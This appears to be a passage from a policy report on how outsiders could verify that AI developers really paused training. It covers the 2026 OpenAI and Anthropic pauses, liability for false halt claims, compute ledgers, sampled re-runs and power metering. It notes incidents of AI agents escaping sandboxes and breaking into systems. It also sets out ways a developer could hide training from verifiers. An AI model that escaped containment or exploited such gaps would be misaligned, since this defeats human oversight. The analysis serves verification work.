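OpenAI's two accounts of its largest run also differ slightly. In August it described its "largest planned" RL run as on hold, which suggests that the run had not started. On September 1 it said that it had "restarted" a large run on August 28. The run may have begun before the hold, or OpenAI may have used "restarted" loosely. The difference matters to outsiders because a halt should cause a visible drop in activity only if the run was already under way. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it did not say how many there were or when they would restart.

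**OpenAI in September.** The next pause followed the incident of September 20, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reported that the company had paused training with tool use on its most capable models until it fixed the flaw, and would never resume training the model involved. Pre-training needs no tools, so OpenAI could have continued a large pre-training run without breaking this promise. But in an October 23 post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had "paused frontier training", without mentioning tools. The restart notice quoted in The Tribune mentions RL training and internal inference. On that evidence, the pause covered internal inference as well as training, but perhaps not all training.

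News reports also disagreed about when the pause began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, placed the decision to pause a few hours after OpenAI's disclosures of September 25. OpenAI later said that training restarted on October 1 after 11 days, which means the pause began on September 20. The company is more likely to be right, since it knew when it stopped its own jobs and the reporters may have used the announcement date. But if the pause began on September 25, it lasted six days, and outsiders have no record that shows which date is correct.

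The same story quotes OpenAI as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI then took 22 days to disclose the restart, twice the length of the pause. Its October announcement set another open-ended condition, that its frontier training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards.

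OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) comes closer to setting a checkable condition. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next, and it uses safety cases to decide whether training can proceed. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. If OpenAI published the date and result of each review, outsiders could compare them with the date of a restart.

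**Anthropic in August.** Anthropic paused "higher-risk RL environments" on pre-release models for "several weeks". An RL environment is a set of tasks with the software that runs and scores them, and a single training run can use many environments. Pausing some of them may stop the run or only change its mix of tasks, without reducing accelerator use. Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which suggests it had stopped a substantial part, but it didn't say how much.

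Anthropic's conditions for resuming were more concrete than OpenAI's. Some environments had to wait until someone reviewed them manually, and others until Anthropic deployed an updated classifier for detecting attempts to escape the test environment. An auditor could look for the review records and the deployment date.

In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software around them. Training could have continued at full speed on the existing environments, and Anthropic did not claim that it had stopped. Readers could easily mistake this freeze, described in the same post, for a halt.

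**When the companies disclosed the halts.** An outsider can observe a halt directly only while it is happening. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic reported its own when most of the work had restarted. OpenAI had earlier paused internal access to a model, and it restored limited access before describing the pause in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The public learned of the other two halts while they were still in effect. The hold on the largest run lasted ten more days, and the September pause lasted six more.

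As of November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published compute figures, electricity records or an auditor's statement to support any of these halts. Diario TI describes OpenAI's October post as the company's own technical account, not a comprehensive independent audit. Outside evaluators were working with both companies on other questions. METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal safeguards, and METR's agreement with Anthropic concerned four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

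Both companies had relevant information. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it said the model's training had used more than 100,000 GPUs at one of its Stargate sites, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave no comparable number for the chips that the pauses had freed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, including some from RL environments. If the transcripts are dated, a daily count from the paused environments would show roughly when each one stopped and restarted.

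### What a false statement could cost

The cost of a false halt claim depends on who signs it, who receives it and who relies on it.

An officer's signature ties the claim to a person who would find it hard to say later that the communications team had misunderstood. Signing a blog post does not create a new offense by itself, but the legal risk grows if the officer also sends the statement to a federal agency. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even when the speaker is not under oath. An officer can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and a company can be fined up to $500,000.

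A false halt claim would probably fall under Section 1001 if a federal agency could use it in an official decision, but probably not if a company officer merely signed a public post. Companies sometimes contact the government directly about such matters. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra's release. A signed letter with dates and sites would expose the sender to more risk than an informal briefing, because a prosecutor could prove exactly what the sender had claimed.

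A developer could state in a securities filing that it has halted training. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers shares in private as well as listed companies, and it can apply to a press release as well as a filing. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A false claim to have stopped training a flagship model for three months would probably be material, since investors would expect later products and lower revenue, but a false claim of an 11-day pause might not be.

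The plaintiff or the government must also show that the company intended to deceive or, in most civil cases, was reckless. Investors who lost money can sue for their losses, as can those who sold too cheaply because they believed the halt was real. For willful violations, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for a person, or a $25 million fine for a company.

A developer preparing to list its shares faces a stricter rule under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement for a public offering without showing that the company meant to deceive them. The officers who sign the statement are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. If investors bought $10 billion of shares and the price fell 5% below the offering price when the falsehood came out, the claim could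 reach $500 million.

**Consumer protection.** Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A halt claim aimed at rivals fits this definition poorly, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether its maker is training another model. It fits better if the company advertises the halt as a reason to trust its products.

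Even then, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, and can then seek a penalty of a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. It can sometimes win refunds for customers, but customers misled about a training halt would struggle to show what they had lost.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the subject. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without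 meaningful human oversight or the model evading its developer's control.

A false claim to have halted training because a model had dangerous hacking abilities would therefore probably break the law, but a false claim that gave only competition or good will as the reason might not. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing these risks, and the law prohibits them from lying about whether they follow it. A developer could make the law cover its halts more clearly by writing the rules for them into that framework. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

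For a large developer, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier invented example, even if the forger were certain to be exposed, its costs would rise only from $20 million to $21 million, against a gain of $500 million. A large investor lawsuit or a prison sentence could change the decision to forge, but investors must show a loss and prosecutors must prove intent.

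SB 53 may do more by raising the chance of detection. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks from retaliation when they report violations to the authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knew about a hidden training run would therefore have some legal protection and a financial reason to report it.

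None of these laws was written to protect rival developers, who would be the main victims of a false halt claim. Rivals could guard against one with a contract that penalized training during the halt, if the contract complied with competition law.

Exact wording increases a developer's legal risk. SB 53, Rule 10b-5 and the FTC's standard all cover misleading statements as well as false ones, but a plaintiff would find it much easier to disprove "no RL training at these three sites since 18:00 on Monday" than "we have slowed the pace of scaling". A company's lawyers may prefer the vaguer statement for that reason. The exact statement is more credible because the legal risk of publishing it would be considerably greater if the developer were lying.

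### A model statement

In September, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. A developer that expects to pause could agree on the wording of its halt statement in advance and fill in the details when it pauses. The company, models and figures in this example are fictional.

> At 18:00 UTC on May 3, 2027, Example AI stopped all pre-training and reinforcement learning on its Alpha and Beta models. The halt covers our data centers in Ohio and Texas and all capacity we rent elsewhere. Inference and evaluation continue but do not change any model's weights. All other training, at all sites combined, will stay below 10²³ FLOP a week. We will resume only after our board's safety committee has approved a safety case for our new containment system and we have published it. We will announce any resumption, even a partial one, within 24 hours, and until then will confirm the halt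 every Monday. The halt is part of our management of catastrophic risk.
>
> Jane Doe, Chief Executive, May 4, 2027

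## Publishing an account of compute use

Example AI, the fictional company in the model statement, still has all its accelerators after it stops training. To show how it now uses them, it can publish a compute account, which is a ledger of its chip-hours. A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour.

### Building the account

1. List the chips. The developer records how many accelerators of each type it has at each site, who owns them, and when any arrived or left. Rented cloud capacity can change from hour to hour, so the developer uses its invoices for that part.
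2. Calculate the chip-hours available. If Example AI has 100,000 accelerators, a 30-day month provides 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours.
3. Assign the chip-hours to declared workloads. The scheduler, which is the software that gives jobs to chips, logs when each job started and ended and how many chips it used. The developer labels each job as pre-training, RL training, evaluation or inference. If training and inference take turns on the same chips and the logs can't separate them, all those hours should count as training.
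4. Report the residual, which is what remains after subtracting the declared uses from the total.

Chips that are broken or waiting for work need their own entry, or they will add to the residual. Breakdowns are common in large clusters. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training the largest model.

A company that uses several types of chip should also publish a separate account for each type, because an hour on one can provide as much computation as several hours on another. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

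Example AI's account might look like this, in millions of chip-hours (the figures are invented):

| Use | 30 days before the halt | 30 days of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 21.6 | 0 |
| RL training | 14.4 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Inference | 21.6 | 36.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Residual | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 72.0 | 72.0 |

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier then check that the declared uses are accurate and that the compute they needed adds up to the expected total. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the data center's operator finally argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain to allow a violation.

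### What a 5% residual could train

Example AI can't account for 3.6 million chip-hours, or 5% of its total. 5,000 chips would provide that many in 30 days. Outsiders can convert these chip-hours to FLOP to find out what a developer could train with them.

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second, which is the figure for Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they average 40% of the peak. The whole company can then perform

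100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second,

or about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and 1.0 × 10²⁶ in 30 days. The 5% residual is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The residual would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model from December 2024. Its technical report gives a total of 2.8 million GPU-hours on a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. But the residual is only about an eighth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reported using to pre-train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A new frontier model would need much more compute. A run occupying all 100,000 chips for three months would use 60 times the residual.

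But a developer that already has a strong model can improve it with much less compute. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3's base model into R1, a reasoning model, mostly through RL training. The residual would be 24 times that amount. Frontier developers probably use far more compute for RL than DeepSeek did, but a 5% residual is still much better evidence that a developer hasn't pre-trained a new frontier model than that it has stopped RL.

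The residual also has to be small enough that using all of it for training would not break the developer's promise. Example AI said it would keep all remaining training below 10²³ FLOP a week, but its residual would allow about 12 times that much. To support the promise, it would have to explain all but 0.4% of its chip-hours.

These estimates may be too low for a developer that is trying to cheat. It could run an efficient job on its hidden chips, and at 60% of peak speed the residual would provide 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 is also about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training. Anyone judging an account should therefore use the highest plausible speed for the residual. Unexplained hours also add up over time. If they stayed at 5% of the total, they would equal the compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model after about seven and a half months, even at 40%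 utilization.

### Re-running a random sample

An employee could hide training in this account by relabeling an "RL training" job as "evaluation". Outsiders can make that riskier by having someone rerun a random sample of the declared jobs.

Before the verifier chooses which work to check, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of its job records, a short string calculated from the records that would change if anyone edited them later. The verifier then picks stretches of declared work at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size. For each stretch, the developer supplies the code, the data and the starting weights, and the verifier repeats the work. The stretch passes if the results match and the work takes about as many chip-hours as the developer declared.

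To check part of a training run, the verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, reruns the training, and checks that it produces the next saved copy. To check inference, the verifier reruns the same prompts on the same model, which should give the same answers. Small rounding differences can change an answer even when nobody has cheated, so Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control these differences.

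A fairly small sample can detect a large lie. If 5% of the declared chip-hours are false, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them, and n draws all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. Twenty draws would catch the developer 64% of the time, and 59 draws would do so 95% of the time. If only 1% of the hours are false, 59 draws would catch the developer 45% of the time, and the verifier would need 299 to reach 95%. These figures hold only if a false entry always fails when the verifier re-runs it. If only half of the false entries fail, the verifier needs 119 draws instead of 59 for a 95% chance of catching the developer when 5% of the hours are false.

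Re-running is also cheap. If each stretch took 1,000 chip-hours, 59 of them would use less than 0.1% of Example AI's monthly total.

The verifier has to compare the hours as carefully as the results. Suppose Example AI's inference needed only 80% of the time it declared. Every answer would match, but the company would have 7.2 million spare chip-hours for training, twice the reported residual. To catch this, the verifier needs to know how fast the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run. They also consider how to account for duplicated operations. A developer that entered the same job twice could pass the check both times.

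Re-running a sample of the declared work can't reveal work the developer never declared. If the account leaves 5% of compute unexplained, the developer could hide training in that 5% without mislabeling anything. It could also train at an undeclared site. Outsiders can partly check the reported total against electricity records, but only for the sites they know about.

The public can't do the re-running, because that requires the developer's weights and code, and often its customers' prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a data center that both sides trust, but concedes that this is "a tall order" for rival states. A company could more easily let an auditor use an isolated part of its own cluster, although the auditor would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the machines.

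New hardware could eventually replace the developer's own logs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are secure processors that sit alongside accelerators. A FlexHEG could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. It would do this inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

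### Why the account should begin before the halt

If Example AI published only the second column of its table, outsiders would see no training in the halt month but wouldn't know how much there had been before. The first column shows that the halt freed 36 million chip-hours, and the two together show where those hours went. Half were left idle, 14.4 million went to inference, and 3.6 million went to evaluation, which grew by 50%. Because evaluation looks much like RL training, a verifier should take extra samples from that row.

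One month is a short baseline because the amount of training varies even without a pause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. If a developer's chips are less busy between such runs, it could announce a pause just as one ends and give up very little. Several months of figures would make such timing easier to spot.

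The developer should also publish the baseline before it pauses training. Otherwise, it could relabel some earlier inference as training to make the drop in training compute look bigger.

A baseline is less useful when a developer postpones a run that hasn't started. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved pre-training of its next frontier model to January to improve its safeguards, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the company's IPO filing also mentions a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model, possibly the same one. Such a delay need not cause any drop in training, since the postponed run was not yet using any chips. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule, including the number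 of chips the developer had reserved, and evidence that the developer wrote it before deciding to wait.

### Idling, leasing or reusing the chips

A developer that halts training still has its chips and still has to pay for them. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic expected to spend on infrastructure over a decade was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

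DeepSeek's V3 report valued a GPU-hour at $2. At that price, the 36 million chip-hours that Example AI freed are worth $72 million, though an hour on newer chips may cost more. By comparison, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. Leaving all of that capacity idle for 30 days would waste roughly $1 billion.

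Idling the chips is the most expensive option. If outsiders can see that the chips are idle, it is also the clearest signal, because a dishonest developer would have to idle just as many to send the same signal.

If the developer leases the chips to someone else, it recovers part of the cost. At half price, Example AI would get back $36 million of its $72 million. The tenant can confirm that it has the chips and is using them for its own work, although a tenant with close ties to the developer might run the developer's training. If the lease outlasts the promised halt, the developer also can't easily take the chips back early.

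AI developers rent capacity from one another. CNA reports that Anthropic has agreements for up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice. With that much notice required, a developer could realistically cancel a rental in response to a halt of several months, but not an 11-day pause. Leasing chips to a rival may also just move the training to another company.

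Using the chips for inference can cost a developer nothing, at least in the short term. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers, and it said that demand exceeded its available compute. Extra capacity might earn less than existing capacity, but a company in this position could well make money by serving more customers during a halt. Because the move could be profitable, a developer's claim to have made it is weak evidence of a pause, and a developer secretly using the chips for RL rollouts could make the same claim.

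The developer could strengthen the claim by slowing the network connections between groups of chips. Training on thousands of chips usually involves moving large amounts of data between them, whereas a chatbot mostly needs to receive and send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves but very slow ones to everything else. According to the paper, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check that nobody restores the fast connections. Such a group could still train a small model or generate some rollouts for RL training elsewhere.

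### What developers disclose now

Investors have learned more about Anthropic's compute than the public learned from its halt announcements. According to its IPO filing, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. The remaining $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A halt might stop training but not research or internal use, so outsiders would need to see spending on training separately.

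According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all work and doesn't explain how it divides the pool. The company also gives no breakdown by chip type or figure for electrical capacity, so outsiders can't confidently convert its spending into chip-hours.

More detailed spending figures would not reveal a pause, because a company whose contracts require payment regardless of usage pays the same whether its chips are training or idle. A half-yearly total is also too coarse to reveal a short pause, since an 11-day pause covers only 6% of the period.

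The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* recounts that the filing's table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public version of October 26. An amendment on November 2 filled in the table, with a total of $895.4 billion. Companies often add information after questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, though not every change has that cause. The obligations show how much computing capacity and other supplies Anthropic has committed to buy, but not how it uses the chips it has.

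Anthropic let METR study how quickly its AI research was speeding up, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the causes of the speedup were "commercially sensitive" and that revealing them could give others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

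A compute account could raise the same concern McCandlish described, though he was not talking about chip counts specifically. The split between pre-training and RL, for instance, would show rivals which approach the company thought more promising. A developer could limit the damage by showing the full account to an evaluator and publishing only total training compute and the residual. METR's report includes a finding of this kind. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

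### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described this as data that frontier companies usually guard as trade secrets.

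Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tester takes text that was not in the model's training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

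OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki says that one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not propose a specific first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

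Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. The measure also misses progress outside pre-training. A model that learns to reason step by step becomes much more capable without getting a better score.

The choice of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also affect the scores. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had the same test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a shared test and a measure that doesn't depend on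 the tokenizer, such as bits per byte.

If a developer published the score of its best base model every month, a level score would be weak evidence of a halt in pre-training. A halt should keep the score level, but according to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and OpenAI was training models throughout that time. The developer could also leave out its newest model. And since the measure misses most of what RL contributes, it would have been little use for checking OpenAI's two-week RL pause in August.

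A sudden improvement would be more informative, because a developer that claimed a three-month halt and revealed a much better base model a week later would have to explain when it had trained the model. The perplexity score could also show progress that a compute account would miss. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer could therefore cut its training compute and still make better models.

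OpenAI's figures show its progress speeding up sharply in 2026. A company trying to look restrained would have little reason to invent that, although one trying to impress investors might. OpenAI says publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but this doesn't make the figures more credible, because a developer publishing false figures would face much the same disadvantage.

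Anthropic may find it harder to follow OpenAI's example. thezvi suggests that the company may have to wait until its post-IPO quiet period ends on December 14, and that investors could ask why such a figure was missing from the filing.

### When a published figure is cheap talk

A developer's statement that "training used 1.3% of our compute in May" is little evidence of a pause if nobody can compare the figure with other data and nobody would be punished for making it up. The decimal place makes the figure look like a measurement, but the developer could publish it just as easily if the true share were 30%.

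Making the same statement in a securities filing is legally riskier for a developer, because investors could sue if it proved false and the share price fell. Anthropic's spending figures are backed by that risk, but they can't show that training has paused. OpenAI published its perplexity scores in a blog post, and outsiders can't repeat the test on its unreleased models.

Re-running declared jobs can deter a developer from faking a compute account, even without a filing. In the earlier invented example, it would take a detection rate above 48% to deter the forger, or above 96% if the penalty came late. If the forger had to mislabel 5% of its chip-hours, 13 random re-runs would bring the detection rate above 48%, and 63 would bring it above 96%, assuming a re-run always exposed a false entry. But if the account had a 5% residual, the forger could put those chip-hours there instead of mislabeling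 them, and no number of re-runs would catch it.

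## Releasing electricity records

Example AI's compute account relies on the company's own chip count and job logs. Electricity records can come from a meter that someone else owns, and every chip needs power to run. A developer can release the billing records its utility already keeps, which show how much energy the site bought in each interval, often 15 minutes or an hour. It can also release readings taken several times a second, but for these it has to let outsiders install a meter. Billing records can show that chips went idle, but only the faster readings have much chance of showing that chips still in use have stopped training.

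### What the utility already holds

American utilities can share a customer's meter readings through a data standard called Green Button. The customer can either download the data and pass the file on, or authorize a third party to collect the data from the utility (Green Button Alliance, 2023). Data collected the second way is better evidence because the developer never handles it. To falsify that data, the developer would have to tamper with the billing meter or recruit someone at the utility.

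According to Green Button's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the data can come in 15-minute, hourly or daily intervals. Utilities first intended the service mainly for households, so a large data center may need its own agreement with its supplier.

The records can also cover the time before a halt. NARUC, the association of American state utility regulators, has a table of data-sharing rules. Its Missouri entry lists at least 13 months of usage and billing data, along with the customer's name, premises and meter. A year of readings gives outsiders a baseline that the developer can't adjust after deciding to pause. The meter details let them check that the readings belong to a site in the halt statement.

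Only the utility's customer can authorize the release of electricity records. If a developer rents its computing capacity, that customer is the landlord or cloud company, and one meter may cover several tenants. Example AI could therefore probably release records for its own data centers but not for the capacity it rents.

A billing meter measures the electricity a site buys, which may be less than it uses. If a site starts its own 60-megawatt gas turbine, its purchases fall by 60 megawatts even if its chips use as much power as before. The developer therefore also has to release output records for every on-site generator, and its gas bills would help outsiders check them.

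Batteries matter less over long periods, because they can only return energy they took in earlier. A battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours could supply 60 megawatts for less than seven hours. It could change the pattern of a day's readings but could not keep a month's total low.

### A 140-megawatt site

Suppose all 100,000 of Example AI's accelerators are Nvidia H100s at a single site. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists the H100's rated power as 700 watts and its idle power as about 100 watts. At full load, the chips use 70 megawatts. Assume the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling use another 70 megawatts, for a total of 140 megawatts.

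This is close to an estimate for a real model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates that training the base version of Olmo 3 32B, an openly available language model, took 1.12 million H100-hours and used 1.51 million kilowatt-hours. That averages 1.35 kilowatts per chip, or 135 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

The table is based on the assumptions that a busy chip uses its full 700 watts and that the other equipment's power use is constant. The last two rows use the shares of idle chips from Example AI's compute account, 5% before the halt and 30% during it.

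| What the chips are doing | Site power | Energy in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All training | 140 MW | 35 MWh |
| All running inference at full load | 140 MW | 35 MWh |
| All idle | 80 MW | 20 MWh |
| Example AI before its halt | 137 MW | 34.3 MWh |
| Example AI during its halt | 122 MW | 30.5 MWh |

If the company left every chip idle, the site's power use would fall by 43%, and outsiders would see the fall in the next 15-minute reading. If it moved every chip to inference, the reading might not change at all. When Example AI halted training, it left half of the freed chip-hours unused, which accounts for the 15-megawatt fall. It used the other half for inference and evaluation, which did not show on the bill.

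Inference can use as much power as training. *WattGPU* (2026) compared 42 language models on several types of GPU and found that most of the GPUs ran close to their rated power while working through a queue of requests, whichever model they were running.

Serving customers is easier to detect in electricity records, because people use chatbots more at some hours than others. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a steady industrial load in hourly data, while inference follows daily and weekly patterns. A stronger daily cycle after a halt would therefore support a claim that chips had moved to serving customers. But Example AI moved only 20,000 chips' worth of time to inference. Even if all those chips ran at full load by day and sat idle at night, the site's power would vary by only 12 megawatts, and weather can also change the cooling load over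 a day.

A fall in power doesn't prove that training has stopped, either. The later training of Olmo 3 32B's reasoning version, which included RL, used about 1.02 kilowatts per chip, a quarter less than training the base model did. If Example AI moved all its chips from base-model training to this later kind, its power use would fall by about 33 megawatts without any pause in training. That is more than twice the fall from its real halt.

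Billing data works best for a developer that leaves its chips idle and says exactly when. News reports and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company's September pause began on the 20th or the 25th. Hourly records from the right sites could have shown which date was correct if enough chips had stood idle. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its total capacity could have the third party publish each reading as a percentage of the average for the month before.

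### What an energy total leaves open

Every calculation takes some energy, so a site's total consumption might seem to limit how much hidden computing it could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit is. They divide the energy E that a machine uses over some period into three parts:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

The developer declares C₁ operations and hides C₂. Each declared operation uses energy r₁ and each hidden one uses r₂, and the machine uses energy E₀ regardless of what it computes. An outsider who knew r₁, r₂ and E₀ exactly could calculate C₂ from the electricity reading and the declaration.

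In practice r₁ varies. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, operations in the same 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. An outsider has to accept as honest any electricity total that works out to a figure in that range. If the declared work took only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the rest of the electricity could have powered hidden work.

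Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the energy total can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have computed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a faster format. It is too pessimistic, since it assumes that hidden operations use only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. But when the researchers ran workloads with and without hidden work that used the same total energy, the hidden work amounted to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

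The limit tightens sharply to 0.059 if outsiders can re-run the declared work, know the clock speed at which it originally ran, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a realistic language model on a chip that never cools down. Re-running alone helps very little, because energy per operation also depends on clock speed, which no outside sensor can yet measure reliably. Even 0.059 is slightly more than Example AI's 5% residual. The researchers measured individual chips and did not calculate a limit for a whole site, where an operator can spread the work more freely.

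### The rhythm of training

Frequent power readings contain information that a total does not. In large-scale training, thousands of accelerators calculate each step together, then exchange results and wait for the slowest before starting the next. They use less power while communicating and waiting, so the cluster's power rises and falls about once a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) shows this cycle in real power traces and notes that the GPUs' power also falls together when training pauses to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights.

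Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled the cycle in AI chips' power use to test whether it could destabilize electricity grids. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and then their power falls by an average of 30%. Ko and Zhu took these values from published research because measurements from the newest data centers are not public.

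At the 140-megawatt site, a 30% fall in the power drawn by the chips alone would be 21 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* gives a swing of 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, assuming they drop all the way to idle between steps. A fast enough meter could easily measure either change.

Inference for many customers usually has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch as others finish.

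### Finding the rhythm with a fast meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. They had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated one. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu and let the pace of each run drift, because overheated or faulty hardware can slow a real run for seconds to hours. They built their own model of inference.

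In each simulated data center, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector classified the large job as training or inference using five minutes of readings.

It divides the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Training should produce a peak that stays at roughly the same frequency from one frame to the next. The detector searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

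V = (sum of L − total movement) / number of frames

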